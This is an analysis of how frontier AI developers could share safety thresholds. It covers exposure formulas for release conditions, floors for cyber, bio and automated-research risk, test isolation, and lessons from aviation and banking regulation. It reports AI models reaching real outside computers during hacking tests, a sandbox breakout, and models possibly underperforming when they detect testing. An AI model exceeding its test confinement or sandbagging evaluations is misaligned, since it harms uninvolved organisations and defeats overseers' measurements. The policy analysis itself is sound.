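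The last arrangement has no such conflict. Its rule might require every developer to add safeguards until another one would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. All three developers accept the same rule, but it requires a protection level of 4 from A, 8 from B and 9 from C. A good common core can therefore be a rule that sets the required level of protection according to risk, and need not be a single level.

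The zero loss in the table depends on everyone measuring risk perfectly. If the rule missed each developer's best level by one point, the total loss would be 3, still less than the simple floor's 6. If it missed each by two points, the loss would be 12, and the simple floor would be better. A developer that estimates its own risk also has a reason to estimate low. A sensible precaution would be to add a low floor to the rule. In this example, a floor of 4 would add no loss, since no developer's best level is lower, and it would stop a company from using a low risk estimate to justify a level of 2.

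The example also assumes that two of the three developers would protect too little if left alone. Evidence from pollution control is more encouraging. Oates reviewed what happened when the Reagan administration returned environmental responsibilities to American states in the 1980s, and found no sign that states competed to weaken their standards. One study he cites found that states spent more on reducing pollution when their neighbours were strict, but did not spend less when their neighbours were lax. However, 88% of state environmental officials in a survey said that concerns about where industry would locate affected their decisions.

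This reassurance may not carry over well to AI. Residents of a state with dirty air breathe it themselves and can vote against the officials responsible, but most people whom a dangerous model could harm have no similar power over its developer. Still, a minimum standard lets a careful developer exceed it and perhaps lead others to do the same, which a uniform standard would prevent.

### One model, several deployments

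A single developer may also need more than one level of protection, because it can release the same model in several ways. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos is less restricted. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing* (2026) that Anthropic had released its predecessor, Mythos 5, only to a limited number of approved partners. A rule that prescribed one set of safeguards per model would be too loose for the public version or too tight for the partners, who may need the blocked abilities to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

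*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify what developers must do as capability rises but include little about who may have access to it. The paper proposes using the existing thresholds and tests to assign users to tiers of access. Its criticism of the frameworks is fair for the written thresholds but less so for what developers do in practice, since OpenAI started a trusted-access programme when it classified its GPT-5.5 model as High for cyber risk in April 2026.

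Anterola and colleagues offer a simple way to bring release conditions into a common rule:

E[H_r] = s_r × E[H]

Here E[H] is the expected yearly harm that AI would add if the public could use the model through an ordinary online service. For a release condition r, s_r is the exposure relative to public access, which has an exposure of 1. If vetting users removed three quarters of the harm, s_r would be 0.25 and the expected harm would be a quarter of E[H].

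The exposure figure is the product of four factors that a developer can influence, plus an amount for leaks, such as theft of the weights. The factors are the share of would-be attackers who get access, how much of the dangerous ability survives the safeguards, how heavily each attacker can use the model, and how often misuse escapes detection. Two companies could therefore reach the same exposure differently, one by checking identities strictly and the other by filtering answers more heavily.

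Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cyberattacks with a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

| Release condition | Assumed exposure (public access = 1) | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
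| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

For vetted access, exposure is about ninety times greater with the strongest attackers than with the weakest. A petty criminal will rarely pass an identity check, but a foreign intelligence service can set up a front company that does.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse to find how much exposure a chosen limit allows. Anterola and colleagues take $1 billion as their benchmark, a figure from California's law on frontier AI. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives 0.0147, so the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The assumed safety filters leave it at about 58%, while restricting the model to vetted users brings it to about 0.5%. This is another form of the scaling rule in the invented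 example. If a weaker model would add $2 billion of harm under public access, the developer would have to remove only half the exposure to meet the same benchmark.

The authors say plainly that their inputs are assumptions. No one has measured the exposure figures, which the authors call audit targets. The harm estimate starts from $500 billion a year of global cybercrime damage, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the permitted exposure would fall from about 7% to 0.7%. The benchmark is also an awkward fit, because California's figure refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small frauds and thefts. The model also excludes any help AI gives defenders.

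A standard should therefore not include the 1.5% figure. The comparison between release conditions is more useful. Public access exceeds the benchmark more than tenfold even at the lowest estimate of cybercrime, so that conclusion does not depend on fine details. The case for vetted access depends on facts that an auditor would have to establish, including how often impostors pass the identity check and how often users get round the filters. A common core could require every developer to measure these things in the same way for each release condition, while letting each developer choose which conditions to offer.

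Many differences between deployments fall outside the common core. A bank and a homework service might build on the same public model and want different rules about financial advice or bad language. Mistakes in these rules mostly affect their own customers, and each knows its customers better than a standards body would.

### A shared rule on isolating tests

Developers test a model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated network to attack. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers. In the summer of 2026 it became clear that models from several developers had reached real computers.

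Anthropic disclosed in July that versions of Claude had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had searched more than 141,000 test runs to find the cases, and that the models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The models had internet access because of "a misunderstanding" between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at OpenAI and Meta involved the same contractor.

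Irregular is a company of about 35 people in Tel Aviv, and one of the few that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, says that Irregular hosted the environment for all three developers. Irregular attributes the cases to one configuration problem and denies that any model made a sophisticated escape. This is Irregular's own account, and a configuration error is probably less embarrassing for the company than a failed barrier, but Anthropic's description is consistent with the account. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's models did break out of their confinement.

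Test isolation clearly belongs in the common core. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in the tests and could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful developer. The right rule also depends little on each developer's circumstances, since no developer's business model requires a test to reach strangers' computers.

The useful part of a common rule on isolating tests would be a required check. Anthropic already meant its tests to stay away from real systems, so a rule that said only "isolate your tests" would probably have changed nothing. The rule could require someone to confirm before each series of tests that the model has no route to outside systems, and to watch for outside traffic while the tests run. Some specialists quoted by StartupCafe thought the coverage had exaggerated the incidents, since the models had instructions to find and exploit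 weaknesses. StartupCafe adds that if reaching real systems was not part of the test, someone should have been monitoring the traffic and stopped the test immediately. The rule should also assign responsibility for the check to either the developer or the contractor, because misunderstandings are more likely when each can assume the other has done it. Developers could still choose how to isolate the model, whether with disconnected machines or a simulated internet.

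The same events show why incident reporting needs common terms. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that a breach at Google belonged to the same group. Irregular says it told all four developers in late July, but they disclosed their cases separately and Google did so last, in September. To anyone following the news, the cases would at first have looked unrelated. A developer that reports a fault early bears the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to others who can then check their own systems. Because of this spillover, developers left to themselves will report too little and too late. With a common deadline and a field on the form for the contractor's name, outsiders could have connected the cases within days.

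### Do identical safeguards fail together?

The contractor's error also supports the objection that standards spread mistakes across the industry. A fault in one company's test environment affected four developers, even though no standard required them to use that environment.

The objection is right about identical safeguards, but it leaves out a drawback of variety. Suppose there are five developers, and a newly discovered trick has a one in ten chance of defeating any given set of safeguards. If all five use the same set, the trick has a 10% chance of working on all of them, and otherwise it works on none. If they use five sets that fail independently, the chance that it works on all of them drops to one in 100,000, but the chance that it works on at least one rises from 10% to 41%.

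Which of these matters more depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so five developers with different safeguards give that person five chances to find a weakness. Variety is much more valuable against harms that become disproportionately worse when many systems fail at once. For example, a single malicious message might make every developer's AI agents act against the businesses that rely on them. If only one developer's agents were vulnerable, businesses could switch to another's while that developer fixed the problem.

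A core that sets outcomes and leaves methods to each developer can deal with both dangers, as long as the required outcome is demanding enough. If the core made each of the five developers cut its chance of failure from 10% to 2%, while their methods stayed different, the chance that the trick works somewhere would fall from 41% to just under 10%, about the same as with five identical sets of safeguards at the old standard. The chance that it works everywhere would be about one in 300 million if the safeguards failed independently. Real safeguards are never fully independent, because developers hire from the same pool of people and read the same research, so the true chance of failure everywhere would be much higher. Still, the required outcome reduces the number of weaknesses, and the variety of methods limits how many of them a single discovery can exploit.

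Developers that are free to choose their own methods may still end up relying on the same suppliers. Four developers used Irregular because few companies do such work, and they may also come to depend on a few suppliers of identity checks or monitoring. The core could require each developer to tell a common body which outside suppliers its safeguards and tests rely on. This would show where one supplier's failure could affect several developers, without forcing anyone to change supplier.

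The core should sometimes require a specific method, because an outcome is a poor requirement if nobody can measure it. Theft of model weights, for example, is rare, so a record with no thefts is weak evidence of good security. It may be better to require a minimum set of security controls that experts already trust, and let developers add their own.

The objection applies most strongly to the measurement procedure, which has to be nearly uniform. If the common test misses a dangerous ability, every developer that relies on it will miss that ability too, however different their safeguards are. The extra tests each developer chooses for itself are the main protection against this. They protect other developers only if the core also requires developers to tell each other about any dangers they find that the common test missed.

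## How can developers who define danger differently share one threshold?

A common core needs a latest point at which every developer must add safeguards, and the natural place to look for it is in the thresholds developers have already published. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues made the fullest attempt so far to combine these thresholds. They arrived at a provisional floor for cyberattacks, no floor for biological weapons, and a working formula for AI that speeds up AI research.

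### Where the wording differs

The table below gives the key words of each company's threshold. OpenAI's cyber and biological entries come from its High level, and Anthropic's biological entry comes from the lower of its two levels.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No threshold |
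| Biological weapons | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds severe harm | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" |
| Automated AI research | A new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of 2024 | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | "double the rate of progress" |

OpenAI defines dangerous cyberattack capability by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines it by the harm the model adds. For biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both consider how much a model helps someone with little training, while Google DeepMind again considers added harm. All three define automated AI research by its effect on the speed of progress, but Google DeepMind gives no number.

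These quotations still match the frameworks now in force fairly well. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), issued in April, keeps the wording of all three thresholds from the 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues used. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 thresholds in September 2026. The quoted Anthropic wording comes from version 3.2 of its policy. Version 3.4 also has no cyber category, and in November the company was still using a doubling of AI progress as its threshold.

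Google's April revision added a lower tier of "tracked" levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. All three companies therefore now have two levels for biological weapons. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the other level is above the one in the table and covers far more dangerous weapons or help for experts, while Google's is below it. Matching the levels by number would therefore pair rules for quite different dangers.

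### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's cyber wording is a capability threshold because it describes an ability. Google DeepMind's is closer in form to a risk threshold, though it gives no numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses that term for a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Its example is a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The British nuclear industry has limits of this kind, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

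Writing down a risk threshold, the amount of risk a company will accept, makes it harder for the company to decide that a model's risk is acceptable just because it wants to release the model. The threshold also helps the company compare dangers and put its safety effort where the risk is greatest. The company doesn't have to commit to particular safeguards before it knows which ones work.

Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and choosing a limit also means weighing possible deaths against the benefits of the technology. Capabilities are much easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

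Giving risk thresholds and capability thresholds different roles suits harmonisation. Developers who shared only a risk threshold could each meet it by estimating their own risk optimistically, while those who shared only a capability threshold would have no common reason for setting it at a particular level.

### One scale for both kinds of wording

Anterola and colleagues build the link between ability and harm with a simple model. For each type of attack j, the expected harm in a year is

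E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

where N_j is the number of attempts, P_j is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h_j is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between a world with the model and a world without it, summed over all types of attack:

ΔE[H] = Σ_j (E[H_j, with AI] − E[H_j, without AI])

Ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, are one example. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, with each success causing $4 million in harm, for a total of $100 billion. It also assumes that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these additional attempts would succeed. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

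Both kinds of wording fit into this calculation. A test of the ability that OpenAI describes provides evidence about P, the chance of success. Multiplying P by the other two terms gives the added harm that Google DeepMind's wording refers to. Developers can also work backwards from the harm they would tolerate to the highest acceptable success rate. On the paper's figures, ransomware and data theft against large companies together add $30 billion a year multiplied by the success rate. If developers agreed to tolerate $3 billion a year from these attacks, the highest acceptable success rate under public access would be 10%. A stricter release condition would allow a higher success rate.

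The translation relies on some uncertain inputs. The 60% comes from a simulated attack. The paper also gives a figure of 8.4%, about seven times lower, which comes from multiplying estimated success rates for the separate steps of a similar attack. It does not resolve the conflict. With the lower figure, the added harm from attacks on large companies would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

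The ransomware calculation also counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers used the model too, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the same formula would give $32 billion for ransomware instead of $12 billion. A standard would have to specify whose attacks count, because otherwise two developers could agree on every number and still get different estimates of the harm.

A more basic difficulty is that most of the total has little to do with the abilities that the cyber thresholds describe. The paper attributes $67.9 billion to Mythos Preview under public access, but $49.65 billion of that comes from phishing, fraud and other attacks that need little skill. Its estimate for a model that never completes the simulated attack is about $49.9 billion, some fifty times its $1 billion benchmark. A developer that applied the benchmark to the total would have had to restrict much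 weaker models long ago.

Better defences might cancel much of the phishing and fraud, since AI also helps defenders. Even if they cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, so the paper's case against unrestricted public access would still hold. But the paper does not derive its cyber floor from the dollar figures, and says the floor would stand even if they changed. The common scale has so far shown how the two kinds of wording relate, but has not produced a threshold that both companies could adopt.

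### A floor for cyberattacks

The shared minimum threshold is based on a test that had to meet three requirements: leading models had not already mastered it, people outside the developers had confirmed it, and it measured something close to the danger itself. Cybench, a popular set of hacking puzzles, was ruled out because the best models solve about 93% of it. OpenAI's in-house version of another test was ruled out because outsiders could not check it. The chosen test is a simulated attack on a corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses. The model has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which is much closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle.

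Under the proposed floor, a developer must add safeguards once its model can complete all 32 steps at a rate distinguishable from zero. The model gets a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes) per attempt. Developers also have to fix the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance, because models complete more steps when they have a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

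| Model | Released | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with a budget of 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 (3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation) |

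The two April releases show why a shared floor would be useful. OpenAI had to add safeguards once it classified GPT-5.5 as High. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required no response. Any limits on access were the company's own choice. Under the proposed floor, both companies would have had to act at the same point.

The rule's statistical test is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding whether a model crosses the floor, but it does not. The test uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way of calculating which true success rates are compatible with the observed results. A model crosses the floor when the lower end of this interval is above zero. Any success puts the lower end above zero, so in practice one completion is enough. The lower end is about 0.25% for one completion in ten attempts, and smaller but still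 positive for one in a thousand.

A model can hardly get through 32 steps by guessing, so even one completion is evidence of a real ability. Still, whether a model crosses the floor of one completion depends partly on luck and the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. A developer negotiating the standard would therefore have a reason to ask for few attempts.

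Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 5% would solve the problem. A model given ten attempts would then need three completions, so Mythos Preview would cross the floor and GPT-5.5 would not. But somebody would have to defend the choice of 5%. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because it marks a clear change from models that never finish to models that sometimes do, and because people will find it harder to dispute than a number chosen by committee.

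Zero successes are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex are listed with success rates below 5%, but ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. To show that its model was below the floor, a developer would need many more attempts.

The leading models have already passed this floor. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did so three months before it was published. The floor could still apply to other developers as their models reach it, including companies that release their weights for download. What comes next for the leading companies is still an open question.

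Anterola and colleagues propose higher floors for models that can find unknown software flaws on their own, and for models that can break into well-protected targets on their own. They want to track these abilities separately because the abilities advance at different rates. Mythos Preview, for instance, was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing attacks that exploit flaws, but its lead at finding flaws was less clear. They suggest testing models on 1,507 tasks built from real software flaws, on which the best systems succeed about 20% of the time, but they do not say what score should require safeguards.

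They see no way yet to harmonise OpenAI's Critical level, which has no counterpart at the other two companies. OpenAI has since placed Astra at that level, judging that it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The developers therefore have the most basis for a shared threshold at a level that their best models have already passed.

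### Why biology has no floor yet

The companies' wording agrees more closely on biological weapons than on cyberattacks, at least at the lower level. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe significant help to people without specialist training, and Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" seems to mean much the same people.

Developers with similarly worded thresholds have nonetheless reached different conclusions. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its threshold in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year, although it said it had no definitive evidence. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini was less capable or Google DeepMind required stronger evidence, because the companies have no common test.

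Anthropic has doubts about its own wording too. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold. It added that many existing models give the "significant help" described in the upper threshold if the text is read very literally, and that it would probably revise the text. Agreeing on this wording would be a weak basis for a standard, because Anthropic itself finds it hard to apply.

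Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network attack used for cyber. They found none that was still hard for leading models, had been validated by several companies, and covered every stage of an attack. Models already score near the maximum on one long-standing set of written questions. On a test of practical virology problems, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use, leading models score about 52%, compared with roughly 22% for human experts, so the test can still measure improvement. But it covers only part of what an attacker would need to do.

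The most complete evidence comes from trials in which Anthropic compares people working with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 raised scores to 1.82 times the unaided level and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just short of the threshold of two times that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so both the rise and the dip could be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Only Anthropic runs these trials, and other companies cannot repeat them.

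The expected-harm model does not fill the gap. For cyberattacks, researchers can compare an estimate with insurance claims, police reports and surveys of victims. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has comparable records. Experts have to judge the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, and researchers cannot test those judgements against real events, however carefully the judgements are collected.

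Anterola and colleagues describe how a floor would work once better estimates exist. A panel of experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of a successful attack, and a computer would combine their answers in many simulated scenarios. The floor would apply if the increase at the 90th percentile of the scenarios exceeded a multiple fixed beforehand, such as two. This rule is cautious because only a tenth of the scenarios need to exceed the multiple. The increase would also have to come from help with the obstacles that currently stop attackers, not from information they could already find. A research consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, is working on the methods for the EU.

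Until then, developers could share a rule about the burden of proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. A common core could require every frontier developer to do the same unless it can show an independent reviewer why its model falls below that threshold. This would stop one company from delaying safeguards because evidence is missing while its competitors add them for the same reason, though their tests would still not be comparable.

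### A floor for automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner and leave people less able to understand or control new models. Anterola and colleagues measure how fast a company's models are improving rather than estimate the harm, because nothing like this has happened before. A company crosses their floor when AI makes progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

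To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones, so the index should remain useful for longer than any single test. If C_n is the score of a company's newest leading model, t_n its release date, and C_(n−k) and t_(n−k) the score and date of an earlier leading model, the rate of progress is

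r = (C_n − C_(n−k)) / (t_n − t_(n−k))

The company has crossed the floor if r / r_0 ≥ 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart, where r_0 is the company's own rate in a fixed earlier period. The period has to stay fixed because a moving baseline would hide steady acceleration.

The authors apply the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months earlier, so they compare Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before it:

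r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year

For the earlier trend they use the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

r_0 = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year

The ratio is 43.58 / 16.36 = 2.66, well below five. Ignoring the three-month condition and comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 raises it only to 3.29. To cross the floor, Mythos would have needed a score of about 175, a gain of nearly two years' normal progress in four and a half months. The scores were read off a chart, and Anthropic calculated them from its own selection of tests, so they are approximate and not comparable with Epoch's public scores.

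The answer is similar for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and o1 (December 2024) at 142.3. That is 16.5 points in 21 months, or about 9.4 a year, so the floor would be about 47 points a year. Both rates are arithmetic on Epoch's public scores, not results from Epoch or from Anterola and colleagues.

GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-5.5 came out 133 days earlier. To cross the floor of 47 points a year, OpenAI would have had to gain about 17 points in that time. Astra scored only 17 points more than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025 and scored 150, so OpenAI could have crossed the floor only if GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5, a model eight months older. Over the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, OpenAI's average rate was about 1.7 times the baseline.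 A baseline period with faster progress would make that ratio lower.

The formula is easy to apply, but it reacts late. A new model's gains come from research that people and older models did earlier, so whatever the new model adds to research will appear only in its successors. Anthropic's own threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed, which is how it could declare the threshold met in November without a model that passed it. The formula does not include forecasts. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, unless auditors recorded when each model became available inside the company.

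Each company's threshold also depends on how fast that company improved during the baseline period. A company that improved slowly would cross its threshold at a speed that a faster competitor could exceed without crossing its own. An industry-wide baseline, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would remove this inconsistency.

The formula also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have bought more computing power. Anthropic's threshold requires automation to be a plausible cause, and the paper suggests checking whether it is. The paper adds that very fast progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because defences against every other danger would have less time to catch up.

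### Is the floor only the lowest common denominator?

The shared threshold was set at five times the trend because that is the least demanding of the companies' rules. Anthropic acts when progress doubles, so a shared minimum that lets a company go far beyond that point seems to permit carelessness.

They defend the choice by calculating how much progress beyond the trend each rule allows. Anthropic's doubling means two years' progress in one year, which is twelve months more than the trend would have produced. OpenAI's rule is progress at five times the trend for "several months". If that means three months, the company makes fifteen months' progress in three, which is also twelve months more than the trend, so the two rules are equally strict on this measure. If it means six months, OpenAI's rule allows twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

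Even with three months, the rules are equal only in that one case. The table below is based on invented speeds and on the assumptions that progress returns to the trend after any burst and that automation is a plausible cause.

| Progress relative to trend | How long it lasts | Extra progress | Anthropic's doubling | Proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 months | 12 months | Crossed | Crossed |
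| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 3 times | 12 months | 24 months | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 4 times | 12 months | 36 months | Crossed | Not crossed |

A company could make four years' progress in one year and remain below the proposed floor. This is a serious gap if the danger builds up through steady acceleration. The floor also draws on only part of the companies' frameworks. Google, for instance, has a further threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A company could reach that threshold without its index score rising five times faster.

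The paper's answer to the general objection is that a floor leaves stricter rules intact. Anthropic could keep its doubling rule, and a developer with no rule would gain one. This is fair as far as it goes. Meta's framework did not cover AI self-improvement in late 2025, so even a weak floor would add a requirement for Meta. Google DeepMind would have to replace "substantially accelerating" with a number. The paper's stated aim is also a floor that every company should be willing to accept.

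A floor does not stop a company from weakening its own stricter rules, though. A company under commercial pressure could drop a doubling rule, as Anthropic dropped its cyber category, and point out that it still met the industry standard. A published floor might make such changes both easier to excuse and easier to notice, and there is no evidence yet on which effect would be stronger.

The objection fails for cyberattacks. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the lowest common denominator of the three companies would be no threshold at all. The proposed shared threshold is stronger because it is based on a point at which the models' abilities visibly changed, rather than on the companies' wording. It would have bound Anthropic in April.

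The same approach could strengthen the floor for AI research. The paper treats the two companies' rules as equal when each allows twelve months of extra progress. That amount could become the floor itself, applied to any period of up to a year. Every row of the table would then cross it. Mythos Preview would still fall short, with about seven months of extra progress over Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic would give up little, because its own rule already covers a doubling sustained for a year. OpenAI would have to accept a stricter rule than the one it wrote, and a better formula would not guarantee its agreement.

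## How do other fields combine common rules with local differences?

A shared threshold does little unless the companies that accept it report honestly and face consequences when they fall short. Aviation, banking, nuclear power and chemicals have all faced this problem. In aviation and banking, governments agree on common rules and apply them to their own companies. American nuclear and chemical companies wrote common rules for themselves, in each case after an accident damaged the whole industry's reputation.

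### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets the common rules for international flying under the Chicago Convention of 1944. ICAO's 2013 paper *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* defines two kinds of rule. A Standard is a specification that states need to apply uniformly for flights to be safe or regular, and they must conform to it. A Recommended Practice is a specification whose uniform use is desirable, and states promise only to try to conform to it.

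Article 38 of the convention lets states depart even from a Standard. A state that finds a Standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, may follow its own rule without permission as long as it notifies ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a Standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has sixty days to report this.

However, a state that falls below the minimum risks losing a benefit. Under the mutual recognition rule in Article 33, Brazil must accept a French airliner's airworthiness certificate, provided that France issued it under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. France can set stricter requirements without losing access to Brazilian airports, but if its requirements fall below the minimum, Brazil no longer has to accept its certificates.

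ICAO asks states to classify each difference they report by whether the national rule is more exacting than the international one, different in character, or less protective. States don't report national procedures that are essentially similar to the international ones but not identical. Each state must also publish significant differences in its handbook for pilots and airlines, and airlines are responsible for knowing what it contains.

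Since 1999, ICAO has run mandatory audits of how well states supervise their own airlines, airports and air traffic control. It publishes the percentage of audit questions each state answered satisfactorily, and issues a public warning if it finds a significant safety concern. ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its aircraft, so other governments decide how to respond. In 2015, after auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. The United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening new American routes.

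ICAO's 2013 paper describes the notification of differences as "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed in their duty to notify had no effective procedure for identifying differences, and 52% of audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Some states struggled to keep up with the number of amendments. Others were unsure what the text required, particularly where a Standard specified a result but not the method. In some cases, ICAO took an average of 22 months after an amendment came into force to publish the differences that states had reported, and the longest delay was 45 months. The paper suggests that these delays may have discouraged states from reporting on time.

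Flying is very safe, but it is hard to credit the notices for that when so many were late or missing. The audits probably put more pressure on countries, because a bad result can cost their airlines money. The weaknesses of the notices look fixable, as ICAO was already moving them from paper to an electronic system in 2013.

A common core of outcomes would leave each AI developer free to choose its methods. The main difficulty would be interpreting what the core requires, since states found rules of this kind the hardest to interpret. Developers would need worked examples of what counts as a difference, which ICAO was still preparing almost seventy years after the convention.

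### Banking

A bank's capital is roughly the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agrees on how much capital international banks should hold. A bank multiplies each asset by a weight for its risk and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital must be at least 8% of this total.

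The Committee's standards have no legal force of their own. As the European Commission's *Public Consultation Implementing Final Basel III Reforms* (2019) explains, each member jurisdiction has to put them into its own law. According to ECB Banking Supervision, the supervisory arm of the European Central Bank, the standards combine prescriptive requirements with elements that each jurisdiction is expected to design for itself. Banks can also use their own statistical models to estimate risk, with their supervisor's approval.

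The Committee makes national differences visible through peer assessment. Supervisors from other countries compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, and the Committee publishes a grade. In 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the third of four grades. The assessment, on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, also has an annex on areas where EU authorities regard their rules as stricter than Basel's. The Committee has no power to punish a poor grade, and the EU kept some of its departures from the Basel text, including lower capital requirements for loans to small businesses. By contrast, a supervisor can order a bank that falls short to hold more capital.

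Comparing laws cannot show how much banks' risk models differ. If one bank reports less risk than another, it may hold safer assets or use a more lenient model. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) separated these explanations by having 17 banks in nine jurisdictions apply their own models to the same hypothetical portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and more complex products. Supervisors then visited six of the banks to find out why their results differed.

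For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of banks' capital requirements for the same assets was between 24% and 30% of the average. If the average were $100 million and the results followed a bell curve, about a third of banks would be more than $24 million to $30 million above or below it. The spread was often wider for single positions and complex products.

Much of the disagreement came from technical choices that few outsiders would notice, such as how many years of past prices a model used and how far a bank assumed that losses in one part of a portfolio would be offset elsewhere. On the largest portfolio, the assumption about offsetting reduced one bank's main risk measure to 40% of the sum of its separate risks and another's to 13%. When the Committee recalculated the main risk measure with the same data period and two other common settings, the spread fell by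 only about a third. The rest came from differences in the profit and loss histories that banks had calculated for the same portfolios.

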